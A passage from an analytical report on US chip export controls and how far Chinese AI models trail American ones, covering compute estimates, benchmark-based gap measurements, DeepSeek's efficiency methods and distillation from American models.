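The two views are largely compatible, because a ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips Chinese companies can make. So far the limits on supply seem to matter more. Huawei's sales show that its customers have few alternatives, but its estimated output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

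It is also unclear how much of the growth is due to the controls. Beijing had named AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 development plan and was already subsidising the industry. On paper, Chinese chips were catching up before the controls could have had much effect. The gap in calculating speed fell from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. Epoch AI now puts the gap at almost sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold next year. Part of this apparent reversal comes from the change of measure, because the earlier comparison uses 16-bit numbers and the later one uses 4-bit numbers.

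Beijing's reluctance to import American chips suggests that it wants to protect domestic chipmakers, even if this somewhat hurts its AI developers. McGuire instead thought that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But the US later offered the H200, a much better chip, and deliveries stalled, which is some evidence against his view.

### The size and shape of the loss

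Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. China actually received 10% of the world's new AI compute. If it would otherwise have kept receiving 20–25%, it lost 50–60% of the new compute it would have received. Counting rented chips raises China's share to about 14% and reduces the loss to 30–45%.

The true loss could be smaller. Nvidia's revenue then included many chips for gaming, and American spending on AI has grown so much since 2022 that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes this mainly to the shortage of chips in China, but Chinese companies probably also have less money to invest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

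China's compute has still grown fast. ChinaTalk's figures imply that it grew nearly threefold a year, from about 63,000 H100 equivalents of imported chips in October 2022 to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents of all chips in the country by the end of 2025. The true rate was lower, because the starting figure leaves out older and domestic chips. Worldwide capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States has received 72% of new compute since 2022, and that its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

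The export controls reduced China's chip supply gradually, and some restricted chips still got through. If compute triples every year, the earlier calculation for a lasting loss of chips implies that a permanent loss of 30–60% would eventually leave China four to ten months behind where it would have been without the controls. The lag would keep widening if the controls also slowed the growth of Chinese compute, as China's falling share suggests.

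Policy could still quickly reduce or increase the loss. By ChinaTalk's count, the three million H200s that McGuire considered for 2026 would have more than doubled China's compute. Strict enforcement of the November rule could instead remove most of the million or so H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent, over a third of the total. The models released so far are almost no evidence of the rule's effect, because existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain licences.

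## The measured gap between Chinese and American models

The compute model, applied to China's chip shortfall, implied that the export controls would leave Chinese developers four to ten months behind where they would otherwise have been. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. These figures are similar but measure different gaps, because the compute model compares China with how it would have done without the controls, while the index compares it with the United States, which China might have trailed anyway.

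### The gap since 2023

According to Epoch AI, the gap varied between four and 14 months over that period. The 14-month gap must date from March 2024 or later, because the index's standard data begin in January 2023. The American model in that comparison was probably GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which Chinese developers seem to have taken over a year to match.

By 2026 the gap was shorter but still varied a lot between releases. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and reduced the gap to five months, since American models had first passed its score in November 2025. By mid-July the gap had grown to between seven and eight months, and Kimi K3 then reduced it to just over four months.

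Another index also shows the gap narrowing between 2024 and mid-2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores each one out of 100 on a mix of tasks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used these scores to measure how long after a closed model each leading open-weight model reached the same level. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026.

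Epoch AI also publishes a gap for open-weight models, which averaged four months from January 2026. This gap differs from the Chinese one because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models. The two gaps are often similar because Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, but a strong American open-weight model could shrink the open-weight gap without changing China's position.

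### How CAISI compares models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The model performed about as well as GPT-5.

CAISI and the ECI both use item response theory, a family of exam-marking methods. The main differences are that CAISI uses results on individual tasks instead of each benchmark's total score, and leaves the slope out of the formula. Without a slope, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on how far its capability is above or below the task's difficulty.

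CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

It then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). With CAISI's error margin of 28 points on each score, the ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

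The difference in success rates implied by that ratio depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, so a test of easy tasks would show almost no gap.

Whole-benchmark percentages also make the difference look smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, an odds ratio of only 4.4. A benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can solve, and averaging over them lowers the ratio. The figure of 12.5 also rests on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability in every field, which fits Chinese models poorly.

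CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter gap. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so it was six months behind. In cybersecurity it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was about four months behind.

The fall in the gap from eight months to six may not be real progress, because CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations. It left ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, out of the GLM-5.2 comparison. On PortBench, a private coding test that CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

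CAISI is part of the government that imposed the export controls, so a sceptic might suspect it of favouring American models. As precautions, it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had any results, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

### Why one model has several gaps

Estimates of how far the same model trails the US frontier differ by months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a much smaller gap than on the ECI. Estimates for the Chinese models released shortly before Kimi K3 differ even more.

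| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Developer's own comparison | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | about 2 months | – | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | up to 2 months, coding only | – | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 months | – | just over 4 months | cybersecurity only |

The measured gap depends heavily on who chooses the benchmarks. On those that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a much bigger gap on benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on.

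Some Chinese developers probably tune their models to public tests, but this explains only part of the disagreement. The private tests are also harder and cover different skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro did just as badly on a public cybersecurity benchmark, with 32% against 71%, and Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks.

The measured gap also depends on how much weight an index gives each skill. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, and argues that the index is a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability. A developer that concentrates on coding agents will therefore look closer to the frontier on this index than on a broader one.

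Even on a single index, the gap in months depends on how it is calculated. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models scoring just below and just above it and got a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting a straight line to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. The fitted lines smooth out the effect of release dates, but they would also hide a real break in the trend.

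All these methods count from the day a model becomes public. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American companies may hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, in which case public releases understate the real gap. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

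### Percentages and months

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, showing that the gap averaged 10–15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% by early October. It also cites Stanford University's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed" by March, when the best American model led by 2.7%.

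These percentages can't be converted into time. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 13% below GPT-5, although GPT-5 came out almost 14 months later. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5, but a different zero point would have given a different percentage. And on mathematics tests where every good model scores above 95%, the gap between good models can't exceed 5%.

Measuring the gap in months gives a different picture of the same period. Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models in March 2026, scored below GPT-5 on the ECI, and GPT-5 was at least seven months old by then. So a 2.7% gap is compatible with a lag of more than half a year. The fall from 15% to 3% may reflect real catching up, but it could also have happened because American models had little room left to improve on the benchmarks Bloomberg uses.

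### Kimi K3's uneven results

Kimi K3 prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the model scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59). The news site Axios announced in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's "commanding lead" was gone.

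Kimi K3 rivals leading American models in some skills. The Decoder reports that it was the first Chinese model to take first place in a ranking of models' web-page code based on people's preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, it finished just behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Kimi K3 was far behind some American models on other tests. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. According to scaling01, its early FrontierMath results were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

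Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it in a simulated attack on a company's network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 stages on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 stages in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

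Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier and reached stage 11. The institutes' overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is uncertain, because they could run only a few tests and based it on a single benchmark. The simulated network result doesn't depend on that estimate, though, and the difference there is large.

Moonshot left most of this out of its own results. It published scores on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cybersecurity, and Moonshot included no serious mathematics benchmark.

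The gap already varied by field before Kimi K3. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On a cybersecurity test it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Chinese and American models have since improved in both fields, and the harder mathematics tests now show a gap between them again.

The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on ECI, which averages over many skills, was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Kimi K3 probably seemed like a big advance because the tests that drew the most attention covered its best subjects.

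### October to December 2026

For about three months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released mostly smaller, cheaper models, while American companies released several flagships, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how this revived doubts about whether Chinese developers could keep up. By October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, even though the gap as Bloomberg measures it, in percentage terms, was at a record low.

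Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored above GPT-6 Astra on the index. That cut the gap to three points. Three days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5, and the gap went back to 12 points.

| Date (2026) | Best Chinese score | Best American score | Gap (points) | Index version |
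|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| 30 April | 54 (open-weight models only) | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| 17 July | 57 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 24 October | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| 27 October | 46 | 58 | 12 | 5 |
| 8 December | 47 | 65 | 18 | 5 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The jump at the end of October came with version 5 of the index, not with a new model. In that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of the index with private questions or answers from 45% to 60% and added harder tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test kept from the old version, but Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, was far ahead on most of the new material.

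Based on the index's published weights, four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points. On a test of scientific research tasks, which counts for 15% of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, which accounts for 3.75 points. The revised versions of a general knowledge and reasoning exam and a physics test add another 4.7. On a new private coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and no open-weight model scored above 28%, which adds at least 2.7.

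The new index therefore revealed a weakness of Chinese models in difficult science and software work that the old one had mostly missed. It provides no evidence that the models got worse in October. It can't show whether secrecy or difficulty matters more, because Artificial Analysis changed both at once.

The increase from 12 to 18 points, by contrast, happened on a single version of the index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65 in November, while the Chinese company MiniMax raised the best Chinese score by only one point, to 47, in early December. By 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten, down from three in January.

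The 18-point gap is less unusual when measured in months. The best American score rose seven points between Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and Claude Fable 5.2, in November. At that pace, 18 points take about five months. American scores probably rose more slowly earlier in the year, so the true gap may be longer.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the company's second scale, the Progress Index, which uses item response theory. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model on this scale 93 days after that model's release, which puts the release in late July. If MiniMax's model is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, as their scores on the main index suggest, the gap had reached about four and a half months by 8 December.

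Both rough estimates are below the seven-month average for 2023 to 2025, although the scales differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would be longer than the average but below the maximum of 14 months. The gap always grows in the time between Chinese flagship releases, so six weeks of data can't show whether this is a lasting slowdown or an ordinary wait for the next release.

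### What the gap would have been without the controls

A gap that keeps returning to about the same number of months may not be a constant lag. That term refers to China's distance from the path it would have followed without the controls, and the United States is only a stand-in for that path. If Chinese developers with free access to chips would also have been seven months behind, the controls had no lasting effect on their best models. If they would have drawn level, the controls delayed them by the full seven months. If they would have been a year behind, they have overshot, perhaps because the shortage led them to find better methods.

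Knowing the gap before October 2022 would help to choose between these possibilities, but the ECI comparison starts too late to show it, and CAISI's trend lines start only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1. The evidence for the earlier period is mainly expert opinion. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind "before DeepSeek emerged" and that the gap has since narrowed to two to three months.

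Zhang's account probably exaggerates the change. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so "before DeepSeek" should include 2023 and 2024, when the gap on the ECI never exceeded 14 months. His estimate of the current gap is also shorter than the ECI's. If he was thinking of 2020 to 2022, a gap of two to three years may be right, but this is one person's recollection.

If it is right, Chinese developers made up well over a year on their American rivals while the controls were in force, so the controls didn't stop them from narrowing the gap. The controls may still have slowed them down. Followers can usually move faster than leaders because they can see which methods work, so with more chips, Chinese developers might have narrowed the gap faster or closed it completely.

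The early ECI data can partly substitute for a baseline. GPT-4 came out only five months after the first controls, and until October 2023 Chinese companies could still legally buy large numbers of slightly weakened Nvidia chips. The long wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4 was therefore probably due more to a late start and less money than to a shortage of chips.

The later trend is also hard to explain by chips alone. In the compute model, a lasting loss of chips causes a lag that starts small and grows as missed experiments add up. But the measured gap was widest in 2024 and had narrowed by mid-2026, even though the controls had become stricter. Something must have offset the missing compute, such as published methods, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) or the advantage of following a leader. The controls could still have kept China several months behind where it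 would otherwise have been throughout this period, even as the gap shrank.

Full recovery is the hardest interpretation to defend, because it requires Chinese developers to have returned to the path they would have followed with unrestricted access to chips, and their share of the world's new compute has been falling. They have partly caught up with American developers since 2024, but that may simply be because Chinese companies started investing seriously. The present gap amounts to a full recovery only if China would have trailed by several months anyway.

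A constant lag best fits the record from early 2025 to July 2026. The gap repeatedly grew to seven or eight months and shrank to four or five, and Kimi K3 fell on the existing Chinese trend. This is good evidence that Chinese developers improved at nearly the same rate as American ones. It is much weaker evidence that the controls caused the lag, because a late start or smaller budgets would produce the same pattern.

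Some evidence also suggests that the lag is widening. On scaling01's fitted ECI lines, the American frontier was rising slightly faster than the Chinese one. If those trends continue, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, compared with a lag of 6.1 months in July. The 11-month estimate has a range of about nine to 14 months, and Mythos Preview's ECI score is itself an estimate. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027.

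The autumn results favour the ECI projection, but one or two new Chinese flagships could change that. If the next one brings the gap back to three or four months, as Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did, a constant lag will still describe the trend better. A flagship that is eight or nine months behind at release would be much stronger evidence of a widening lag than any score from the middle of a release cycle.

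## How Chinese developers built models with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer making up for part of its chip shortage, because it publishes detailed technical reports. Its methods greatly reduced the compute it needed, but many came from elsewhere, and its rivals could use them too. Chinese developers also trained on the outputs of American models and rented Nvidia chips abroad, and the United States is now restricting both.

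### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the methods in detail.

The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or part of a word). V3 divides most of its parameters among many small networks called experts. As *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, while some shared experts process every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Compute depends mainly on the parameters in use, so V3 took about an eighteenth as much as an ordinary model of the same size would have. This comparison overstates the saving, because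 an ordinary model of that size would probably be more capable than V3.

Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves other chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training to discourage this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's routing score, which it lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused.

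V3 also compresses its working memory. A language model uses earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it normally stores a large set of numbers for each earlier token. V3 stores a much smaller summary and reconstructs what it needs. This mostly helps when the model is serving users, because long conversations otherwise fill up a chip's memory.

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of its training calculations. This saves memory and in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can make the small values around it inaccurate. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling the numbers in small groups. It also found that the H800 rounded too much when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. To fix this, it moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after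 every 128 steps. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit method changed the training error by less than 0.25%.

Slow links between chips were the remaining problem. DeepSeek spread the experts over groups of eight servers, which on its own would have made the chips spend about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers scheduled the work so that the chips processed one batch of text while the data for another were in transit. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. With both measures, nearly all of the communication took place while the chips were calculating.

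### What the $5.6 million figure leaves out

DeepSeek needed 2.788 million GPU hours to train V3. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of them, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the training cost comes to $5.576 million.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Because it is based on a price per GPU hour, it also leaves out salaries, and it probably omits the cost of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3. In the compute model described earlier, experiments drive algorithmic progress, so the figure is a poor measure of how much compute DeepSeek needed to reach V3.

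DeepSeek-V3's final training run still used relatively little compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed about as well or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's mixture of experts can therefore account for nearly the whole difference in GPU hours. By this rough measure, each of DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful work per hour as each of Meta's. The 8-bit numbers and careful scheduling seem mostly to have offset the extra work of moving data between experts.

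### From R1 to V4

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of the same size as V3. R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that work. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to train. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only four months earlier.

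The training run that DeepSeek couldn't complete on Huawei chips was reportedly for R1's successor. DeepSeek's next major generation, V4, arrived in April 2026, 15 months after R1. The failed run may explain some of that wait, but without a public schedule we can't measure the delay.

Huawei's chips have been more useful for serving models than for training them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes preparations to run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on a Huawei system, with DeepSeek's H800 setup as a reference. In the H800 setup, more than half of the text in users' prompts matched text the system had already processed. Reusing the stored results raised each chip's prompt-processing speed from about 4,000 to 9,200 tokens a second.

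Between R1 and V4, DeepSeek openly acknowledged that a shortage of compute had limited its models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on its December 2025 model, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge compared with leading rivals to its smaller amount of training compute. The company planned to fix this with a larger pre-training run. V3.2 also typically needed longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model like that shifts some of the demand for compute from training to serving, where Chinese companies are also short of chips.

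V4-Pro, the larger of two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Multiplying active parameters by tokens suggests that its pre-training used about three times as much compute as V3's had 16 months earlier. At that rate, pre-training compute grew a little over twofold a year, slower than the nearly threefold growth in China's total compute by ChinaTalk's count. The calculation leaves out compute for reinforcement learning, which may have grown faster.

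DeepSeek also reduced the computation and memory V4 needs for long documents. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much working memory. Another method, which runs communication and computation at the same time, was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in general serving. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this isn't evidence that Huawei's chips can handle a full training run.

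DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI used a broader set of tests and estimated that the model was eight months behind.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

DeepSeek's success popularized the argument that export controls backfire because scarcity leads to innovation. At least one of DeepSeek's training choices was a direct response to the controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with US rules. During training, DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation among several chips.

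But this only helped DeepSeek recover some of what it had lost by using the slower chip. With H100s, it wouldn't have faced the same problem. Much of its other work on communication dealt with links between servers, which the H800's restrictions didn't affect, so a company with H100s would also have benefited from that work.

The timing also counts against scarcity as the main cause. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, two years before the controls. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model, also a mixture of experts, in late 2023. DeepSeek's contribution was to use a much smaller share of the model at a time:

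| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |

That is a big change. Developers short of chips have a strong reason to make it, but those with many chips also have a reason, because the same method lets them train a better model with the compute they have.

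Whether V3's efficiency was exceptional depends on which model it is compared with. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to match a given model 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a developer should by then have been able to match GPT-4 with about a ninth of its compute. V3 used more than that, but it was also a better model than GPT-4, so it was probably close to the trend. V3 looks far more impressive next to Llama 3.1, which came out only five months before it. The trend implies a 1.7-fold saving over that time, and DeepSeek achieved an 11-fold one. But Meta had chosen a conventional design when mixtures of experts were already available, so part of that gap reflects Meta's caution.

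It is also unclear how scarce chips were for V3's final run. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were only about 1% of the A800s and H800s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers had bought. The shortage probably mattered more for experiments and for larger models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

Hardware restrictions became much more severe after V3. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold, which rule changes could reduce to 3.54-fold. If scarcity strongly drove innovation, Chinese developers' efficiency should have improved faster than that of their American rivals as the gap grew. V4's savings on long documents are large, but American companies publish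 too little about their models for a fair comparison.

Scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is only weak evidence that it sped up their overall progress, as an overshoot would require. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so even an innovation caused entirely by the chip shortage would help American developers, who can apply it with far more compute.

### Moonshot and Z.ai

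Chinese companies need chips for more than final training runs like DeepSeek's. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, ran short of chips to serve users after it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025. Demand overwhelmed its servers, and it limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number. The Asia Society, an American policy organisation, cites this in an article that argues for keeping the controls, and adds that DeepSeek's service often slows down or fails.

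Z.ai lost potential revenue, and with it some of the money for its next model. A capability index doesn't measure this kind of damage. In early 2026 Tang Jie, the company's founder, suggested that the gap with the United States might be widening. He was in a good position to know how short of compute his company was, but he may also have hoped to win it more support. The measured gap for the first half of 2026 doesn't support his suggestion.

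Z.ai has tried both to save compute and to build bigger models. Its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has a base of 750 billion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match those with two to three trillion. But its next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about three trillion parameters, so Z.ai evidently doesn't see better design as a replacement for size.

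Moonshot depended more on foreign hardware. Cornelißen (2026), citing The Information, reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese developer can achieve without advanced American chips. Much of its success may show only that the controls still had a large gap.

### Distillation as a substitute for compute

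A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Normally, a developer has to spend a lot of compute on a model's failed attempts before it learns to solve hard problems. With distillation, the stronger model's owner has already spent much of that compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because a team could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

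AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Later papers describe researchers at Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan using American models more systematically. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

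American companies allege that some of this distillation breaks their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports both allegations. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges across Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026).

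Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about distillation. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard in AI development. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The technique is indeed standard, and the dispute is about using it on another company's model without permission. DeepSeek used its own models as teachers when it built V4, training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and then distilling them into a single model.

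A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation can't replace most of a developer's compute. If the 23 million exchanges linked to Moonshot averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A developer still needs a strong model before such examples are of much use. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training. The stages after pre-training that turned V3 into a finished assistant included distillation from R1 and took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU hours.

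Distillation helps a follower approach the frontier much more than it helps it move ahead. A model that only imitates its teacher has no examples of how to solve problems the teacher can't. The follower also has to wait for access to the teacher, and by the time it has trained its own model, the leader may have a better one. The follower can go further with its own reinforcement learning, but that takes more compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

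The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag of three to six months to grow to nine months if they lost access to distillation completely. That would mean distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, but the article doesn't explain where the estimate came from, so it deserves little weight.

This dependence affects how to interpret the steady gap between Chinese and American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that Chinese developers owe to their own chips, staff and data from those they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Chinese progress would slow down too, to the extent that it comes from distillation. By the same reasoning,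 a Chinese developer that keeps pace with the frontier hasn't necessarily regained the ability to progress at that rate on its own.

### The delays of November 2026

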